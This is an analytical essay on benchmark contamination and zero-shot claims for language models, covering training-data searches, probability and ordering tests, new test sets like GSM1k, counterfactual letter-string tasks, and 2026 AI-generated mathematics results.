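Training data can resemble a test problem more or less closely. In one letter-string problem, for example, *a b c d* becomes *a b c e* and the solver has to change *i j k l* in the same way. For this problem, the table lists what the training data might have contained and which senses of "zero-shot" each kind of exposure rules out.

| In the training data | Example | Defeats "no direct training on the task"? | Defeats "no such problems in the data"? |
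|---|---|---|---|
| The exact item | the same puzzle with its answer | Yes, for that item | Yes |
| A paraphrase | "If abcd turns into abce, ijkl turns into ijkm" | Yes, for that item | Yes |
| The same template with other values | *a b c d* to *a b c e*, *p q r s* to *p q r t* | Only in large numbers | Yes |
| The same family of tasks | letter strings that need sorting, or that contain doubled letters | Only in large numbers | Yes for Li and Flanigan; for Hodel and West, if these count as variants |

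Brown and colleagues define "zero-shot" only by what the prompt contains, so the training data doesn't affect whether a result is zero-shot in their sense. Webb and colleagues mean that nobody trained the model on the task, so the number of similar puzzles in the training data matters as much as how closely they resemble the test items. A few puzzles on a web page hardly count as training on the task, but fifty thousand generated ones do, even if none of them matches a test item.

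Some kinds of exposure also help more than others. A model that has seen the exact item with its answer needs only to recall the answer, while one that has seen just the template must still apply the rule to new letters, which takes some generalisation, though perhaps of a narrow kind. Seeing a question without its answer helps much less, and Li and Flanigan do not count it as contamination.

### Searching the training data

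Developers usually check for contamination by looking for overlapping text. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a test, and for GPT-4 it looked for matching strings of 50 characters. Only someone who has the training data can do this. The search can also raise false alarms, as Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) point out in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. A reading test with passages from Wikipedia will match any training data that includes Wikipedia, even if the questions and answers appear nowhere in it. More seriously, the search can miss contamination, because a change of wording or file format can be enough to prevent a match.

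Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such searches miss. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a test problem but teach everything needed to solve it. For instance, one test problem is to write a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a program that does the same job with a different method and different variable names.

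To find such pairs, the researchers used one model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and picked out the training texts whose vectors were most similar to those of the test problems. They used a second model to classify these candidates as duplicates or not, and checked its classifications against their own on 190 pairs. They searched all the data from the later stages of training but only 1 per cent of the data from the first and largest stage. Even so, they found a duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best overlap filter would have removed 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together would have removed 11 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1 per cent of the MBPP ones.

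These percentages may make the filters look worse than they are. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, so some of the easy cases were probably gone before the search began. Also, not every semantic duplicate should count as contamination. Programming courses teach how to flatten a list, and a student who learned the method there isn't cheating by using it in an exam. But having learned it in a course would disprove a claim that the student worked it out alone.

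Some of the overlap was verbatim. Late in its training, Olmo 3 went through reinforcement learning on puzzles, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Those puzzles included exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported the model's score. The team has since fixed the error. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the overlap only because Olmo's training data is public, and they warn against assuming that Olmo is more contaminated than models whose training data is private.

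### Tests on the model's probabilities

Researchers without the training data can look at the probabilities a model gives to a text. Training raises the probability of whatever is in the data, so an unusually high value suggests that the model has seen the text. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, used the average log probability per character:

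```
(1 / number of characters) × sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens)
```

But a text can also be probable because it is easy to predict. Min-K% Prob, a refinement of the test, therefore averages the log probabilities of only the least probable tokens, for example the lowest 20 per cent. A text that the model has never seen usually contains a few tokens with very low probabilities, such as an unusual name, whereas in a memorised text even such tokens tend to have fairly high probabilities. The researcher still has to set a cut-off between "seen" and "unseen" using texts whose status is certain. Neither version of the test suits letter strings, because they are short and almost any model will give *l* a high probability after *i j k*, whether or not it has seen the puzzle before.

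Oren and colleagues found a way to do without the cut-off. A published test is usually a file of problems in an order that has no meaning. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to favour that order, while a model that trained on it will tend to give the published order a higher probability than others. The researcher joins the problems into one long text, records its log probability, then shuffles the problems many times and records the log probability of each new order. The p-value is:

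```
p = (shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (shuffles + 1)
```

If the published order beats all of 99 shuffles, p is 1/100. A model that had never seen the file would produce this result only one time in a hundred. This does not mean the training data has a 1 per cent chance of being clean, because that chance also depends on how likely it was to be clean before the test.

With this formula, getting a very small p-value requires an enormous number of shuffles. The researchers therefore also split the file into about 50 pieces. For each piece, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. They use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

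They tried this on a small model they had trained on data containing ten planted test sets. For one set that appeared ten times, the p-value was about 2 in 100 billion. The three sets that appeared once had p-values between 0.16 and 0.48, so the method missed them. Detection became reliable at around four copies. The researchers found little sign of contamination in four public models. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral on a set of science questions, was borderline given how many tests they had run. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, applied the same method with a threshold of 0.001 and flagged several multilingual datasets in versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma.

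The order test detects only verbatim copies of a whole file, so it would miss a paraphrase or a web page that discusses three of the problems. It also requires the model's log probabilities. It would have been useless for the Digit Matrices and the letter strings, because no published order existed when OpenAI collected GPT-3's training data. Webb and colleagues had access to GPT-3's log probabilities, so the test might have been worth trying on the older verbal analogy sets, although these contain only 80 to 374 problems each. Now that OpenAI has withdrawn the model, nobody outside the company can run the test on it.

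### Asking the model

A model that has memorised a test item may be able to continue it, so researchers give it the beginning and check whether it produces the rest word for word. A match is strong evidence of memorisation if nobody could have guessed the wording. Li and Flanigan did this with Spider, a set of questions about databases whose answers contain the names of tables and columns. They left those names out of the prompt and counted how often a model still produced exactly the answer in the dataset. Across models, the correlation between this count and accuracy on the task was 0.88.

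A model's failure to continue the text is much weaker evidence. According to earlier research that Oren and colleagues cite, tests of memorisation begin to work only when a text has occurred 10 to 30 times in the training data. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first pair of words from verbal analogies and the openings of stories, and found no sign that it had memorised the rest. For letter-string problems, even a successful continuation would not show whether the model had memorised the ending or solved the problem, because both produce the same answer.

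Asking a model whether it knows a kind of problem, as Webb and his colleagues asked GPT-3 about letter strings, is an even weaker check. A language model has no list of its training texts to consult, and Li and Flanigan report a case where this kind of check failed. The training data of Alpaca, a small open model, includes eight examples of a task about the tone of film reviews and four of a task about metaphors in headlines, but Alpaca produced none when they asked it for examples of either task.

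A positive answer is also ambiguous. Li and Flanigan made the same request to text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3 used in the analogy study, and it supplied examples for 13 of 16 tasks. One of these was the headline task, whose dataset came out in 2023, after the model. The dataset may have leaked to OpenAI before publication, but a model that follows instructions well can also make up an example from a description of the task.

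The letter-string example that Hodel and West got from ChatGPT has the same weakness. Even if GPT-3 had produced the example, this would have shown at most that its training data included text about this type of puzzle, which Webb and his colleagues had already conceded was possible.

### New, private and generated problems

Preventing memorised answers is safer than trying to detect them, and the simplest way to do it is to write new problems. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Each writer saw three problems from GSM8k and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps, without help from any language model. They produced 2,108 drafts. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and 1,419 drafts passed. After another quality check and a selection to match the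 size of the answers in GSM8k, 1,205 problems remained, which the team called GSM1k.

A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8k points to contamination only if the GSM1k problems are no harder, so the team checked their difficulty. People trying to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8 per cent of the time, and guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k, also did about equally well on both sets.

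In 2024, some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 dropped by 6 per cent but still solved more than half of the new problems, so memorised answers could account for only a small part of its score.

The drop is also an imperfect measure of memorisation. Models that gave GSM8k a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave GSM8k a fairly low probability. Llemma, a mathematical model, gave it a high probability, and its public training data contained a few of the test's problems, yet its score barely dropped. Zhang and his colleagues suggest that some developers had collected training problems similar to GSM8k, or had picked the version of their model that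 scored best on it. Either could raise a model's score on GSM8k even if the test was not in its training data.

The team kept GSM1k private to keep its questions out of models' training data. This protection was imperfect, because testing a company's model meant sending the questions to the company. The team also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, so later models may have been trained on it.

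Another option is to use problems that appeared after the model's training data was collected. Li and Flanigan compared 12 models on 16 datasets of different ages. In 51 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset was newer than the model's training data and the model could not give examples of the task. The model did significantly better than always giving the most common answer in only one of the 51. Li and Flanigan conclude that models rarely succeed at such tasks without contamination. But they left out five combinations in which the model could give examples, all involving the three newest versions of GPT-3. Those versions account for only seven of the 51, so the result is mostly about older and weaker models.

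A dataset's recent release date does not guarantee that a model was trained without its contents either. One of the newer datasets consists of statements from the US central bank, and its creators tested GPT-3 models on it before releasing it. Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then used those inputs to update its models.

Researchers can also use a program to generate a new problem for every test by putting different values into a template. This rules out exact copies, but the model may still have trained on problems from the same template. Researchers can test for memorisation indirectly by altering known problems, or they can use problems that nobody has solved, since the model can't have memorised the answers.

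### Practice on similar problems

Even if a test item is new, a model may have trained on others of the same kind. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much this raises accuracy. They rewrote half of the puzzles in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, and trained Olmo 3 on the rewritten versions, along with solutions from a stronger model. Its accuracy on the originals of those puzzles rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent. Accuracy rose just as much on the other half, which was not used in training, but hardly changed on a separate collection of detective puzzles. The researchers call this "shallow generalization" because the gain extends to new items from the same test but not to related tests.

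Other tests gave different results. Rewritten logic-grid puzzles did not help, and one way of rewriting them lowered the score. Rewritten Python exercises improved performance on a related programming test from 55 to 67 per cent, which looks more like ordinary learning. The detective puzzles are also a weak comparison because they may have been too hard for a moderate improvement to show. Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent on them, and guessing would give about 24.

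In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed 500 rewritten MuSR puzzles, four for each of 125 originals, into 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the half of the puzzles that had not been rewritten than the same models trained without the puzzles. But the rate of four rewrites of each puzzle per 10,000 examples came from the Python exercises, and the search of Olmo 3's data had found no duplicates of MuSR. A training set in which one example in twenty resembles a single test is probably an extreme case.

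It may be less extreme for models that train on synthetic puzzles. Developers now often generate reworded training problems on a large scale, so Spiesberger and colleagues think their figures understate the contamination of closed models. A model from 2026 that solves a new letter-string problem may have been trained on thousands of them. It was reasonable to believe that GPT-3 had no direct training on analogies, but the same claim about a current model would need evidence.

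The problems from the analogy study are no longer new either, because Webb and colleagues put the Digit Matrices and the letter strings online with their paper. De Varda and colleagues used Mixtral in their later replication. That model came out about a year after the Webb preprint, so its training data could have included the problems. Anyone who repeats the study today should generate new problems, preferably in a new format.

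### What GPT-3 could have seen

Webb and colleagues write of the Digit Matrices that they "can be sure GPT-3 had never been exposed to problems of this type". In their supplement, they treat only the absence of the items themselves as certain, and call earlier training on similar problems "extremely unlikely". This weaker claim is better, since nobody outside OpenAI could search the training data for similar problems.

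Even new items could have leaked in one way. If the team had tried the matrices on an earlier version of GPT-3, OpenAI could have used those inputs to train text-davinci-003, much as Li and Flanigan suspect it did with the central bank statements. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the inputs would not have included an answer key.

In their reply to Hodel and West, Webb and colleagues say it is "simply not plausible" that these materials or highly similar ones were on the internet before the study. They add that the matrices are unlike common text because they rearrange the familiar sequence of digits from 1 to 9. This is true of many of the problems, but some of the rules follow ordinary counting order. Even then, a model that has often read "3, 5, 7" must work out from the grid that this is the rule and where it applies. Memorised answers are therefore a very unlikely explanation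 for correct responses to the matrices.

Memorisation is harder to rule out for the letter strings, given the concession that GPT-3 may have trained on similar puzzles. Hodel and West quote Webb as telling *MIT Technology Review* that if the test examples are in the training data, "we really can't conclude much of anything". But he was talking about the test examples themselves, and the concession is about other puzzles of the same kind. The two sides disagree more about how closely training text must resemble a test item to undermine the result than about what GPT-3 was trained on. Answers to the puzzles that continue *cold cool warm* are probably less likely to have been memorised than answers to the plain ones, because these puzzles combine letters with everyday words in an unusual way.

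The items in the other two tasks were not new. Three of the four sets of verbal analogies, as well as the stories, were in a file that anyone could download with a published paper. Webb and colleagues think a web crawl is unlikely to have picked up this file, though OpenAI could have added it to the training data separately. The fourth set, from the SAT, had gone only to a few researchers. The radiation problem is widely available on the web, and GPT-3 could name the year and journal of the original study. GPT-3 also solved the problem with the help of less well-known stories, but Webb and colleagues advise caution about this result.

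### Whether anyone could show that variants were absent

Hodel and West want proof that variations of the problems were also absent from the training data. For paraphrases and items from the same template, a developer could come close to proving this. Spiesberger and colleagues took about two days on eight processors to turn Olmo 3's later training data and a sample of the rest into vectors. Searching everything would take far more computing, but a large company could do it. The result would still fall short of proof, because the model used to check possible duplicates missed 30 per cent of one kind of CodeForces duplicate.

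No search could rule out more distant variations, because nobody has defined what counts as one. An alphabet chart contains the sequence that letter-string puzzles rely on, a school exercise may ask what comes after *j*, and a line of code may replace a letter with the next one. If these all count as variations, no model that has learned to read could solve a letter-string puzzle zero-shot. Hodel and West's demand becomes reasonable if it is limited to puzzles in which the solver must find the change in one string and apply it to another. Webb and colleagues could not meet even this narrower demand for the letter strings, and for the matrices they could only point out that the format was new.

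Researchers could also measure how much such exposure helps. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, nobody has yet evaluated a language model with a strict, verified separation between its training data and the test. Researchers could search an open model's training data for letter-string puzzles, remove all they find, retrain the model and compare the scores. A much cheaper experiment would be to add a known number of puzzles to the data and see how much the score on new ones rises. If adding a few dozen made no difference, it would hardly matter that GPT-3 may have read some on the web, but if it was enough to produce scores like GPT-3's, letter-string puzzles would be poor evidence of a general ability.

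## Previously unsolved problems as evidence

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved when its developers collected the training data. Unsolved problems are also a stronger control than shuffled alphabets or newly written arithmetic. Those tests rule out memorisation of the exact item, but a model can still solve them with methods that many web pages explain. A routine method probably wouldn't solve a famous problem that specialists have failed to solve for decades, because they would have tried it first. This argument is weaker for obscure problems, which may be open only because hardly anyone has worked on them.

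This evidence also fails if the problem had already been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main list of those problems, pointed out within days that the model had only found published solutions. Lists like Bloom's lag behind the literature. From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on his list changed from "open" to "solved", but according to Quanta Magazine (2026), people had solved some of them years earlier.

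Unpublished work is harder to rule out. A commenter on the blog thezvi suggests that mathematicians typed their ideas about open problems into ChatGPT and that OpenAI trained newer models on the conversations. This is speculation, and such conversations would rarely contain a whole proof, but a good partial idea can be much of the work of solving a problem.

### Checking a proof by computer

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, unlike an answer to a letter-string puzzle, whose scoring people can dispute. Experts sometimes need months to find out whether a proof is valid. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean, one of the programs used for this, takes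 a theorem and its proof written in a formal language and accepts the proof only if every step follows.

This means no grader has to judge whether the proof is valid. A reader still has to check that the theorem in the Lean file matches the one in the paper, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's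 *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases.

One of the results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the strip. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The Lean version of the theorem is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so readers can easily check that it states the intended result. The three-hour average does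 not apply to this result, because OpenAI did not get it by its standard procedure. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

About 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The three papers that OpenAI withdrew the day after release had none. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean is designed to catch, had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

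According to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code did more. For such papers, the machine check supports only the result proved in the code, and experts have to check the rest.

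### Who did the work

A proof is evidence about a model only to the extent that the model, rather than its users, supplied the reasoning. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI described how the work was divided for an earlier set of results, from August 2026. An internal version of its model Astra found arguments that settled or advanced ten open problems, using tokens that would have cost customers roughly $2,000. People then turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each. People may have repaired gaps in the arguments, but by OpenAI's account they joined in after the model had found the main argument.

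First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, used problems that had already been solved but whose answers were kept secret. Eleven mathematicians took ten research problems from their own unpublished work and gave AI systems a week to solve them. None of the problems had ever been on the internet, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and at first claimed six solutions, then withdrew one. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company notes that correctness is hard to establish for these problems without expert review, and its revised count is an example of why machine-checked proofs are useful.

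### One success and a success rate

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can solve a previously unsolved problem, but showing that it solves such problems reliably also requires knowing how many times it failed.

A model's failures would weaken an existence claim if luck could explain its success. Guessing on 4,000 eight-option matrix problems would give about 500 right answers. But nobody produces a valid proof of a hard theorem by guessing, so one proof is enough to convince even a sceptic who thought the claim unlikely at first, provided the problem was really open and no person supplied the main idea.

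For reliability, the October figures give

```
372 / 4,000 = 9.3 per cent
```

if progress of any kind counts as success. If only full solutions count, 63 per cent of 372 is about 234, and the rate falls to 5.9 per cent. The three withdrawn papers make almost no difference.

Other trials produced very different rates:

| Trial | Problems tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, OpenAI's model | 10 | about 5 | 50 per cent |
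| OpenAI's August results | about 500, by rumour | 10 | 2 per cent |
| OpenAI's October release, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 5.9 per cent |

The figure of 500 is hearsay that theHigherGeometer passed on in September. If it is right, an announcement of ten successes left out some 490 failures. The mathematicians had already solved the First Proof problems, so each was known to have a proof that a person could find, whereas an open problem may have no proof of manageable length, or none at all. The 50 per cent for First Proof therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI had a better model in February than in October.

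A success rate therefore depends on the set of problems as well as the model, and OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complained that the company had not explained how it selected them or given its failure rates. The total of 4,000 gives an overall failure rate, but not one for each field or level of difficulty. If half of the problems were far beyond the model and the rest within its reach, the overall success rate of 9.3 per cent would be too high for the first half and too low for the second.

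The success rate also leaves out what happened in the other 3,600 or so cases. A model that reports being stuck is much more useful than one that offers a false proof, but both would have the same success rate. Someone who receives a proof from the model wants to know what share of the proofs it offers are correct, which the success rate doesn't measure.

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by using a list of problems that someone else compiled beforehand. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests counting solutions from existing lists, such as Hilbert's problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems, though it calls this measure crude. A comment on the newsletter Understanding AI describes a Google DeepMind project that tried nearly every open Erdős problem and integer-sequence conjecture already written in a formal language, and settled 5 to 10 per cent. Epoch AI, a research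 group, has built FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved research problems on which different models can be compared. Such comparisons are useful because models have different strengths. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that two models in First Proof each solved several problems that the other could not.

### Whether the model only recombined known techniques

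A sceptic can accept that the answers were new but still object that the model merely combined techniques it had read about. Some of the proofs fit this description. The zeta function paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and his colleagues quote one reaction that rates its originality as "nothing much". In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) is more generous about the release as a whole, writing of "clever new ideas" in all 372 results.

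Human mathematicians would often fail a test that excluded known techniques. Roman Sauer, another contributor to the collection by Proofs and Prompts, repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. One of his own is to replace a manifold (a kind of curved space) with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. He found this trick in the model's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. If Sauer was reasoning when he carried the trick into a new area, the model's reuse of it doesn't by itself show that the model wasn't reasoning.

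The objection is stronger with a specific account of how a model could recombine techniques without reasoning. Some text in the training data may have already connected the technique with the problem, so that the model only had to recall the connection. Researchers can look for such a text. Alternatively, the model may have tried combinations blindly until one worked. But there are about 166 million ways to choose three techniques from 1,000, and the model would still have to fit the three together. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an average result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, which would allow at most 20,000 trials even if each needed only 1,000 tokens. The model must have had some way of telling which techniques suited the problem and how to adapt them.

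Psychologists call it analogical reasoning when someone chooses a technique because a new problem shares some structure with an old one. Using Sauer's trick on two distant problems resembles applying the general's divided army to the tumour, if nobody had already written down the connection.

Blind search is a more plausible explanation for counterexamples. One violating object is enough to refute a claim about all objects of some kind, and a computer can sometimes find one by trying many candidates. The record of AI systems would be weaker evidence of reasoning if they had mostly found counterexamples, but Leech and colleagues count only 78 among the 372 October results, or 21 per cent. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement. Blind search may not explain all of the 78 either, because some counterexamples take a long argument to construct.

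### Zero-shot, humanlike and GPT-3

A model can't have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem, but it may have practised on the same kind of task. Developers train reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, on large numbers of mathematical problems. If such a model proves an open conjecture, the proof is new but not zero-shot in the sense of Webb and his colleagues. The October results may well be zero-shot in the narrower sense of Brown and colleagues, which concerns only the prompt. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check the other prompts for worked examples or hints.

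The results also do not show that the models reason as people do. Lean checks whether an argument is valid, and a valid argument can come from a process quite unlike a mathematician's. OpenAI's summaries of the model's reasoning cover only ten results, and they are too few and too condensed to settle the question.

A critic can accept every proof in the release and still doubt that GPT-3 solved letter-string puzzles by reasoning, because GPT-3 answered each puzzle directly, while the October model worked for the equivalent of hours on an average result.

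## Testing with altered problems

Researchers can test a model like GPT-3 by altering problems that it already solves. Unsolved mathematical problems would be no use, because the model would fail them all, as nearly everyone would. An altered problem, or variant, should require the same reasoning as the original but look less like anything in the training data. For example, anyone who sees that *a b c d* becomes *a b c e* by moving the last letter one step along the alphabet can do the same with a reordered alphabet, provided that the new order is in front of them. A model that reasons should therefore do almost as well on the variant as on the original, but its accuracy should drop sharply if it relied on familiar sequences, such as *e* following *d* in text.

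Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They treat a task as a function that takes a problem and a set of conventions and returns an answer. For example, 27 plus 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine. In base nine, the solver still adds column by column, but carries at nine instead of ten. 7 and 2 make nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1, and then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again. Wu and colleagues call a variant that changes a familiar convention in this way a counterfactual task.

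Wu and colleagues built 11 pairs of ordinary and counterfactual tasks. One counterfactual task used an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and another used chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the counterfactual tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conventions.

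The researchers did not try to find conventions that were missing from the training data. The test included base eight and base sixteen, for example, which programmers often use. A counterfactual task therefore measures how much a model depends on the familiar convention. It is evidence about zero-shot reasoning in the strict sense only if the variant is also new to the model, as a randomly shuffled alphabet almost certainly is.

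### What else can lower the score

A drop in score is evidence that a model relies on familiar material only if the variant isn't also harder for a solver who reasons. Most adults would probably make more mistakes adding in base nine than in base ten, but that wouldn't show that they can't add. Researchers can check whether a variant is harder by giving both versions to people. Hodel and West use human scores only for this purpose. They deny that doing better or worse than people is evidence for or against reasoning in GPT-3, since adults would outscore children on these puzzles even though children can reason.

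A model may also fail because it has misread or ignored the new convention. To detect this, Wu and colleagues added comprehension checks, simple questions that a solver can answer only by using the new convention. In base nine, for example, they ask for the number after 18, which is 20. They relied on intuition to choose questions simpler than the task itself. If a model fails the check, its score on the task is not a valid measure of its reasoning under that convention. A model that passes knows the convention but may still lose track of it in a longer problem.

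An altered problem should have only one defensible answer. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, most people change *i j k l* to *i j k m*, but *i j k e* is also defensible under the rule "replace the last letter with *e*". An alteration that makes the unintended reading more attractive will lower the score even if the solver's reasoning is sound.

### A shuffled alphabet and a longer step

Hodel and West altered the letter-string problems in two ways. They doubled the interval, so that a letter moves two places instead of one, and they replaced the ordinary alphabet with a randomly shuffled one. This is one of their problems with both changes, showing only the parts of the alphabet that the solver needs:

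```
Alphabet:  x y l k w b ... t n j r q a ...

x y l k  becomes  x y l b
t n j r  becomes  ?
```

In the example, the last letter changes from *k* to *b*, which is two places later in this alphabet (*k*, *w*, *b*). The last letter of the target is *r*, and the letter two places after it is *a* (*r*, *q*, *a*), so the answer is *t n j a*.

Hodel and West made 50 problems of each of the six types in the original study and gave them to text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3 that study used. They also tested 121 students at the University of Washington, who each solved 18 problems, one of each type in three versions: the original, one with the longer interval, and one with both changes. The students did about equally well on all three versions. With both changes, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems in four of the six types, including the one above. It did about as well as before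 only at deleting a repeated letter and sorting a jumbled string, where every letter of the answer is already in the problem.

Webb saw the altered problems before Hodel and West tested any students, and he expected people to find them much harder too. The students' scores contradict this, which is good evidence that the variants were fair in difficulty. However, the students, unlike GPT-3, got an extra example problem to introduce the shuffled alphabet.

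The comprehension check was much weaker. Hodel and West gave GPT-3 problems with the shuffled alphabet but without the longer interval, and counted it as understanding the alphabet if it kept at least 30 per cent of its original accuracy. If it had solved 90 per cent of the original problems, it would have passed with 27 per cent. That would be a large drop, and it would hardly show that GPT-3 could use the alphabet. GPT-3 still failed the check on one type of problem, in which a letter moves backwards. Hodel and West also count its success at deleting and sorting as a sign that it understood, but a solver can delete a repeated letter without looking at the alphabet.

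A better check came from Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They gave models a partly reordered alphabet and simply asked which letter came next. When the question involved a letter that had moved, GPT-3 was right 76 to 85 per cent of the time. The problem above takes four such steps, two to understand the example and two to find the answer. If GPT-3 got each step right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would solve

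```
0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41
```

or 41 per cent of such problems. Hodel and West's alphabet was more thoroughly shuffled, so the true figure could well be lower, but trouble with reading the alphabet probably doesn't account for a score below 10 per cent. Nor does it explain why GPT-3 also did worse on most types when only the interval changed and the alphabet was the ordinary one. Webb and his colleagues blame the need to count along the sequence, which is a different kind of difficulty.

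GPT-3 therefore had at best a narrow ability to solve letter-string problems, at least when it had to answer immediately. We cannot tell from these scores whether it lacked the idea of a successor in an arbitrary sequence or had the idea but could not carry out the steps.

### Reordering the alphabet by degrees

Hodel and West used a single shuffled alphabet. In a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, making seven alphabets for each number. They also made alphabets of symbols that are not letters. Every prompt listed the alphabet and called it fictional, even when the order was the usual one, so the added instruction could not explain a difference in scores. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 263 people answered 14 problems each.

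On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while all three models did worse as the alphabet became stranger, and worst with symbols. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over all alphabets including the ordinary one. Generalisations are complications that the original study added, such as doubled letters or a reversed order.

| Generalisations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People minus GPT-4 |
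|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.754 | 0.488 | 0.350 | 0.452 | 0.302 |
| One | 0.358 | 0.333 | 0.175 | 0.271 | 0.087 |
| Two | 0.317 | 0.194 | 0.131 | 0.219 | 0.098 |
| Three | 0.260 | 0.160 | 0.078 | 0.195 | 0.065 |

GPT-3's score on problems with one generalisation excludes the symbol alphabets because OpenAI had withdrawn the model before it could be tested on them. This makes the score look somewhat better than it should compared with the other scores.

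Almost all the evidence against the models comes from the simplest problems. On the harder problems, the gap between people and GPT-4 shrinks from 30 percentage points to between 6 and 10, mainly because people did much worse, not because GPT-4 did better. On problems with three generalisations, both had low scores that hardly varied from one alphabet to another. A solver who fails most of the original problems can't do much worse on the altered ones, so a steady score there isn't evidence of robust reasoning in people or models. People also did much worse on symbol problems with one generalisation, so those variants were not equally difficult and provide little evidence about the models.

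For GPT-4, that evidence holds up under both other checks. In the earlier paper, Lewis and Mitchell report that GPT-4 named the next or previous letter correctly at least 93 per cent of the time in every kind of alphabet, so it had understood the new order. The evidence is less clear for GPT-3.5. In alphabets with two letters moved, it named the previous letter correctly only 49 per cent of the time when a moved letter was involved.

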